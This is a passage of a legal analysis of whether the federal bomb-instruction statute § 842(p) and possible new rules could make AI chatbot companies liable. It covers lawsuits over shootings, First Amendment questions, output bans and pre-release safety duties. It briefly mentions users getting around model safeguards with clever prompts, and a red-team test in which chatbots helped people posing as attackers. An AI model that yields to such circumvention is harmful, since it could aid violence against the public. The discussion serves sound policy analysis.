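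A company's general awareness that some of its users are violent is almost certainly not enough, because the statute refers to what "such person" intends. Courts have taken a similar approach in other areas of law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of victims of an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, even though the plaintiffs argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms. In copyright cases, courts have required proof that a website knew of specific infringements or was wilfully blind to them. Henderson and colleagues drew on both *Taamneh* and the copyright cases to argue that general knowledge of a model's dangerous advice would probably not make a company an accomplice.

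**Human review.** The case against a company would be strongest if an employee read a user's plan and the company let the chatbot keep helping him. Bomb instructions given before the employee read the conversation would not become a crime, but instructions given afterwards might be. The company can avoid this risk by closing the account. Section 842(p) does not require it to call the police, because the offence is teaching or distributing the information. Even for the later instructions, a prosecutor would have to combine the employee's knowledge with an answer that software wrote and the employee may never have seen, a step courts have not tested.

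Companies sometimes discover dangerous users. ABC News reported that a leading AI company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. In lawsuits over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew from the suspect's use of ChatGPT that she was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). They also claim that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies the claims.

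These suits concern a failure to warn about a shooting, so they do not test § 842(p). If a similar dispute arose over a bomb, a court would have to decide what a company knows when some employees believe a user is planning an attack and more senior ones overrule them.

Companies also use software to flag dangerous messages, and no court appears to have decided whether a flag that no employee has read counts as knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that the company built the filter to detect such messages and should not escape liability by replacing a human reviewer with software. The company could reply that courts attribute to it what its human agents know, and that the filter also flags messages from novelists and chemistry students. The company's argument seems stronger under the present wording, because an unread flag is at most a reason to suspect someone. That might have been enough under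 the rejected reasonable-cause standard.

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to prove that a company knew something by combining what different employees knew. A federal appeals court accepted this in 1987, in a case against the Bank of New England, but other courts have been sceptical. The theory might help prosecutors if one employee had seen a user's threat and another had seen his question about explosives, but it would not help if no employee had seen either.

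In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that a defendant is wilfully blind to a fact only if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning of it. This is stricter than the Justice Department's 1997 view that awareness of a high probability alone was enough. A company that leaves private chats unread is probably not wilfully blind to any one user's plan, but a company that receives an alert about a particular user and orders its staff not to open it is much closer to wilful blindness.

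Henderson and colleagues warned that mental-state requirements may give developers a reason not to check their models' outputs. Section 842(p) creates some of this incentive, since a company that never reads its model's conversations is hard to convict. However, a company that discovers a user's plan can still protect itself by refusing to help him further.

### One request in four variants

Suppose a man plans to bomb a federal courthouse and kill the people inside. He asks a chatbot how to make the bomb, receives a usable answer and shows it to nobody. The table gives the likely result under § 842(p) for four variants of this case, assuming that the model's developer is a separate company that cannot see the service's chats. He uses a company's online service in the first three variants and runs a downloaded model on his own computer in the fourth.

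| Request | User | Company running the service | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated purpose | Intent: no. Knowledge: no. | Intent: no. Knowledge: no. |
| Stated violent purpose | Intent: no. Knowledge: no. | Intent: no. Knowledge: probably yes if an employee read the message before the answer went out, unclear if only software processed it. | Intent: no. Knowledge: no. |
| False innocent pretext | Intent: no. Knowledge: no. | Intent: no. Knowledge: no, unless an employee knew the truth. | Intent: no. Knowledge: no. |
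| Downloaded model | Intent: no. Knowledge: no. | No company is involved. | Intent: only if it released the model to further such crimes. Knowledge: no. |

The user avoids liability under § 842(p) in all four variants only because he does not share the answer. If he sent it to an accomplice who had agreed to plant the bomb, he would satisfy both parts of the statute in every one.

The law is least useful when a user lies about his purpose. A would-be bomber who expects a refusal has an obvious reason to lie, and a company that believes him does not know what he intends. If he runs a downloaded model, he can describe his full plan to it and the developer will still not learn of it. The statute is most likely to apply to a company when the user reveals his plan, which is also when the company's safeguards have the best chance of stopping him.

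### Section 230 and the 2023 analysis

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. It does not bar a prosecution under § 842(p). Under section 230(e)(1), nothing in the section impairs the enforcement of several named federal criminal laws or "any other Federal criminal statute".

That exception does not help state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, and Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. In their cases, it matters whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's information. Henderson and colleagues thought this would depend on how the system works. A system that only quotes existing web pages resembles a search engine and is more likely to be immune, while a model that writes new text is unlikely to be. A company may further weaken its claim to immunity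 by hiring people to shape the model's answers.

Since then, at least one important ruling has gone against immunity. Henderson and colleagues had cited the dismissal of a suit against TikTok over a "Blackout Challenge" in which children had died, but in 2024 a federal appeals court revived the case, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech.

Henderson and colleagues expected the law on aiding crime to exclude liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases", even if no immunity applied. They thought users would often be more exposed to liability than companies. For defamation, they proposed dropping the state-of-mind requirement and asking instead whether the developer had followed standard practices for reducing false statements. They did not extend that proposal to criminal law.

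Their discussion of criminal speech does not mention § 842(p) and relies mainly on cases about people who meant to help with a crime, such as *Rice v. Paladin*. Now that *Arthur* has upheld the knowledge limb, a company that knows about one user's plan to bomb people is at greater risk than their general conclusion suggests. They also called proof of a developer's mental state "nearly impossible at the scale of modern systems", which still seems right for most conversations. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that employees had discussed a particular user before an attack, and company records of such a discussion would make proof much easier.

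### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT for advice on weapons and timing, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Since ChatGPT is not a person, any charge would have to be against the company or its employees.

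Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that the state subpoenaed OpenAI about its policies on users' threats, and that Uthmeier said he was considering whether the corporation could be criminally liable. An OpenAI spokesperson told WPTV, a Florida television station, that after the shooting the company identified an account believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to the police. In a private lawsuit over the same attack, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would also be its natural defence to a charge under the knowledge limb.

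Florida's investigation is not a § 842(p) case, since state prosecutors are conducting it and the weapon was a gun. The Canadian dispute does not involve § 842(p) either. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province has also sued OpenAI for not alerting the authorities.

Uthmeier also sued OpenAI on 1 June, and in September he made a further filing to restrain the company's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Earlier in September, he promised to push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). That suggests he doubts existing law is enough.

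## What would a rule for AI modelled on this law look like, and would it work?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an AI rule modelled on § 842(p). Lawyers have argued at length over whether governments may restrict what AI systems produce, but the arguments described here do not rely on the statute or on the Justice Department's 1997 study. The closest in subject matter is *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* by Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. He wants the law to penalise outputs that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. His passage on dangerous outputs does not mention § 842(p), and he would not make guilt depend on intent or knowledge, which is the central requirement of that statute.

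A legislature starting from § 842(p) could copy it unchanged, loosen its mental-state requirement, drop that requirement and ban certain outputs outright, or impose safety duties on developers without regulating individual answers. The table applies these designs to the courthouse bomber of the previous section. It shows the legal position of the company running the chatbot, except in the last column, which covers the developer whose model he runs on his own computer. The bomber's position is the same under every design because they all target suppliers.

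| Design | No stated purpose | Stated violent purpose | False innocent pretext | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy both limbs | Not liable | Probably liable if an employee knew of the plan, unclear if only software processed it | Not liable, unless an employee knew the truth | Not liable, unless it released the model to further such crimes |
| Reasonable cause to believe this user plans a crime | Not liable, unless there were other warning signs | Probably liable, even if nobody read the message | Depends on how believable the pretext was | Not liable, because it cannot see the user |
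| Ban on listed outputs | Liable | Liable | Liable | Depends on whether the ban covers releasing a model that can produce them |
| Safety duties on developers | Liable only for breaking a duty | Liable only for breaking a duty | Liable only for breaking a duty | Liable only for breaking a duty before release |

### Keeping or loosening the mental state

Copying § 842(p) into a rule for AI would add very little, because the law already applies to companies. A legislature could more usefully define its terms, specifying whether a company distributes its chatbot's answers and whether an automated alert that no employee has opened counts as knowledge.

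Even so, the knowledge limb lets prosecutors rely on knowledge where ordinary accomplice law generally requires more. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two prosecutions of businesses used by criminals. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough to make a business an accomplice.

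A general-purpose chatbot is much more like FedEx than like Backpage. But if a rule for AI copied this law's knowledge provision, a company could not defend itself by saying it treated all customers alike once it knew that a particular customer intended to commit a violent crime.

Replacing the knowledge requirement with reasonable cause would mainly affect companies that ignore their own alerts. One such alert came in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated review system flagged extensive activity by one ChatGPT user and a safety team grew alarmed, according to a Mother Jones article listed in the AI Incident Database. Under the looser standard, a company could not protect itself by leaving an alert unread. But the change would do little to stop a bomber who lies well, and nothing to stop one who downloads a model. It would also give companies a reason to cut off anyone whose messages look odd.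 The Justice Department saw the same problem in 1997 with the instructor and the slightly strange student.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so the rule's reach depends on which risk counts. If it is the risk that this particular user plans a bombing, the prosecutor must show that somebody at the company knew of that risk, and the rule is close to the existing one. If it is the risk that some user somewhere will misuse the model, every developer that knows its safeguards sometimes fail is exposed to prosecution, including developers of downloadable models. Juries have been reluctant to go that far even with physical products. Just Security describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire killed three people in a Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the defect and put savings first, but the jury acquitted.

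Supreme Court decisions leave it unclear whether a recklessness standard would be constitutional. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court accepted recklessness as the minimum mental state for punishing threats. But Henderson and colleagues explain that in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration only by reading it narrowly to cover purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific unlawful acts. *Hansen* looks like the closer precedent because instructions, unlike threats, do harm only if somebody uses them.

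### Banning the outputs themselves

A ban on listed outputs would cover a would-be bomber who hides his purpose or lies about it, because his purpose would no longer matter. Courts would also not have to look for a guilty mind behind text that software wrote. Salib argues that output rules are unavoidable for technical reasons. Developers do not write a model's internal rules by hand and cannot yet interpret them well, so a legislature cannot just require safe code. Somebody has to examine the model's outputs and attach consequences to them. Salib suggests these could range from liability for each dangerous answer to an order not to release the model, or even to destroy it.

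He also wants the law to cover answers about less dangerous chemicals, such as tear gas and rat poison, as a margin of safety. Users regularly find ways around safeguards, so a model that readily explains these but refuses to explain the nerve agent VX may need only one clever prompt to explain VX as well.

Salib advises legislators to concentrate on material help with especially dangerous compounds rather than forbid outputs about chemistry in general. That advice is hard to reconcile with penalising answers about rat poison, which plenty of people, including chemists, teachers and novelists, have ordinary reasons to ask about. His margin makes more sense as a test before release, where a regulator could treat such an answer as a warning sign, than as a penalty for each answer to a real customer.

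A ban could exempt verified laboratories, but novelists have no licence that a company could check. Companies would probably also refuse more than the law required, since a wrongful refusal would harm them much less than a prosecution. Courts have worried about this effect before. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* discusses a suit against the publisher of a mushroom guide that had allegedly described deadly species as safe. A federal appeals court rejected the suit, asking whether any author would risk writing about a topic that might lead to physical injury. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warns that users may also give up AI tools rather than risk a visit from the police.

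### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

How broad a ban could be depends largely on whether the output of a language model counts as speech under the First Amendment, which no appeals court has settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, took his own life. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that she was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that such output is speech. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, and according to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, several civil liberties groups supported the request. The case then settled with the question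 still open, and Conway's ruling binds no other court.

Salib would answer that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. A video game's designer builds it to express something, whereas a chatbot's makers want it to be able to output practically anything. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI has a message about them. Users are not speaking through the answer either, since they are asking for something they do not already have. The model has no constitutional rights, and a company has speech rights only through the people in it.

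Salib thinks the First Amendment still protects people's interest in hearing AI outputs and in using them as tools, but less strictly. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear, and *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), which upheld zoning rules for adult cinemas because they aimed to prevent crime. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison go further in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), arguing that models have no communicative intent, so their outputs are generally not speech and users have at most a weak right to receive them.

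The other side points to the people who build and use the model. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia*, argues that developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model, and that users add their own expression through their prompts. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, compares a developer to a newspaper editor, so that even a company's decision that its model should not help build illegal weapons is an editorial choice. But Barthold puts more weight on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. He argues that the right to read such material extends to what a chatbot writes.

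The argument from the reader is the stronger of the two, and *Lamont* is a problem for a deferential test. The publication came from China, so the case was also about Americans' access to foreign speech, and the government lost. *Kleindienst*, which Barthold calls "a wash", concerned who may enter the country, where courts give the government unusual latitude. *Renton* also supports a ban less than it appears to, because the city restricted where cinemas could operate but did not close them. These cases suggest that courts would examine a ban on AI answers more closely than Salib expects, though they don't show that bomb instructions deserve the same protection as political propaganda.

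Whether AI outputs are protected speech matters much less for a copy of § 842(p) than for a ban that ignores intent. *Arthur* upheld the knowledge limb against a First Amendment challenge to a human teacher's conviction, so the law does not depend on treating AI outputs as something less than speech. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues more generally that categories of speech the First Amendment does not protect remain punishable when a chatbot produces them. A ban that ignores intent lacks this support. If outputs are protected, the government would have to show that the ban is the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. Atkinson and colleagues add that stopping models from telling users how to build a bomb might then count as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks, which courts almost never allow.

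Even Salib thinks a narrow ban on instructions for something like VX might survive the strict test. He expects a broader ban, with a margin of safety around those instructions, to fail. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much ordinary chemistry a ban may cover.

### What does a chatbot add to a library?

The 1997 study found that a ban on manuals would protect nobody while other books held the same content. If courts apply the strict test to an AI ban, the availability of the information elsewhere suggests that the ban achieves little, but under Salib's lighter test it helps the government, because people can still learn and communicate by other means.

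The old objection still has a lot of force for explosives. The Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber used a chatbot, but his case does not establish that he would have failed with a search engine. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as would-be attackers to ten popular chatbots, and that DeepSeek's ended a conversation about rifles by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" That is good evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much a real attacker gains.

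The best reply is that a chatbot is more like a tutor than a manual. It can answer follow-up questions, correct a reader's mistakes and fit general facts to a particular plan. The history of § 842(p) partly supports this, since prosecutors charged Arthur over his private lesson and not his manuals. GAO's testers likewise worked faster but learned no new facts. Saving an attacker weeks of work matters, particularly if he would otherwise have given up. But nobody knows how often that happens, and without a rough estimate, a ban on AI answers about conventional explosives is hard to justify while the manuals stay on sale.

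Biological weapons are different because published information has not been enough for terrorists so far. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, observes that since 2001 terrorists have made only crude weapons of mass destruction that killed few people. It expects that AI and synthetic biology will probably enable them to create pathogens. If a lack of expertise held them back, an AI system that supplies expertise could change the outcome even if every fact it used were already in print.

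Some evidence suggests that AI systems have the relevant knowledge. In April 2025 researchers tested leading models on expert-level virology and laboratory procedure, and models such as GPT-4o beat most human virologists, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. An article in Lawfare noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all disclosed models whose biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts. The article said these models probably still lacked critical weaponisation skills, but newer models have since replaced them. A written test cannot show whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

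AI may also produce information that no library holds. Salib cites research in which an AI system designed new toxic chemicals, and the argument that the information is already available does not apply to such output. Section 842(p) covers both pipe bombs and pathogens, which does little harm when guilt depends on intent. A ban that ignores intent would need to cover far fewer weapons, and the case for including biological weapons is much stronger than the case for ordinary explosives.

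### Duties before release

Section 842(p) lets police make an arrest before an attack, but only after someone has supplied the instructions and investigators have found out about it. That may be good enough for a pipe bomb, but it is a poor way to prevent a pandemic. Salib points out that the threat of damages cannot prevent one either, because no company could pay for the harm. The maximum fine under § 842(p) would be small for a large AI company, although its employees could still go to prison.

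Legislatures have so far preferred to regulate how developers manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law bans any output or makes a developer guilty because its model gave a particular answer.

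SB 53 would probably not cover the courthouse case. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It does not list help with building a conventional bomb. The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. California has thus written the availability argument into its statute and drawn much the same line between explosives and biological weapons as the evidence suggests.

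Disclosure rules are more likely than bans to survive a constitutional challenge. Lyons expects courts to strike down most rules about what chatbots say, but thinks they would apply a more lenient test to transparency requirements. Atkinson and colleagues see some risk that courts would treat mandatory safety reports as compelled speech, but note that judges are more lenient toward purely factual disclosures in commerce. Rules that go beyond disclosure are riskier. Barthold objects that a legal "duty of care" amounts to "a duty to censor" when the product is speech.

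Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a much stronger rule, under which developers would need government approval before releasing a model, as manufacturers do for an aircraft or a drug. This would cover downloadable models, which § 842(p) can barely restrict, because the review would happen before anyone could download them. They think such a scheme could survive a First Amendment challenge if it gave developers proper procedural safeguards. They are less confident that it would work in practice, because Congress would have to authorize it and agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

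Governments could also intervene earlier, by restricting the data that models learn from. Fordham University's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons* describes a proposal by the law professor Doni Bloomfield and colleagues to control new biological data that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such controls might work for data that laboratories have yet to produce, but they would not work for explosives, because the instructions have been in libraries for decades.
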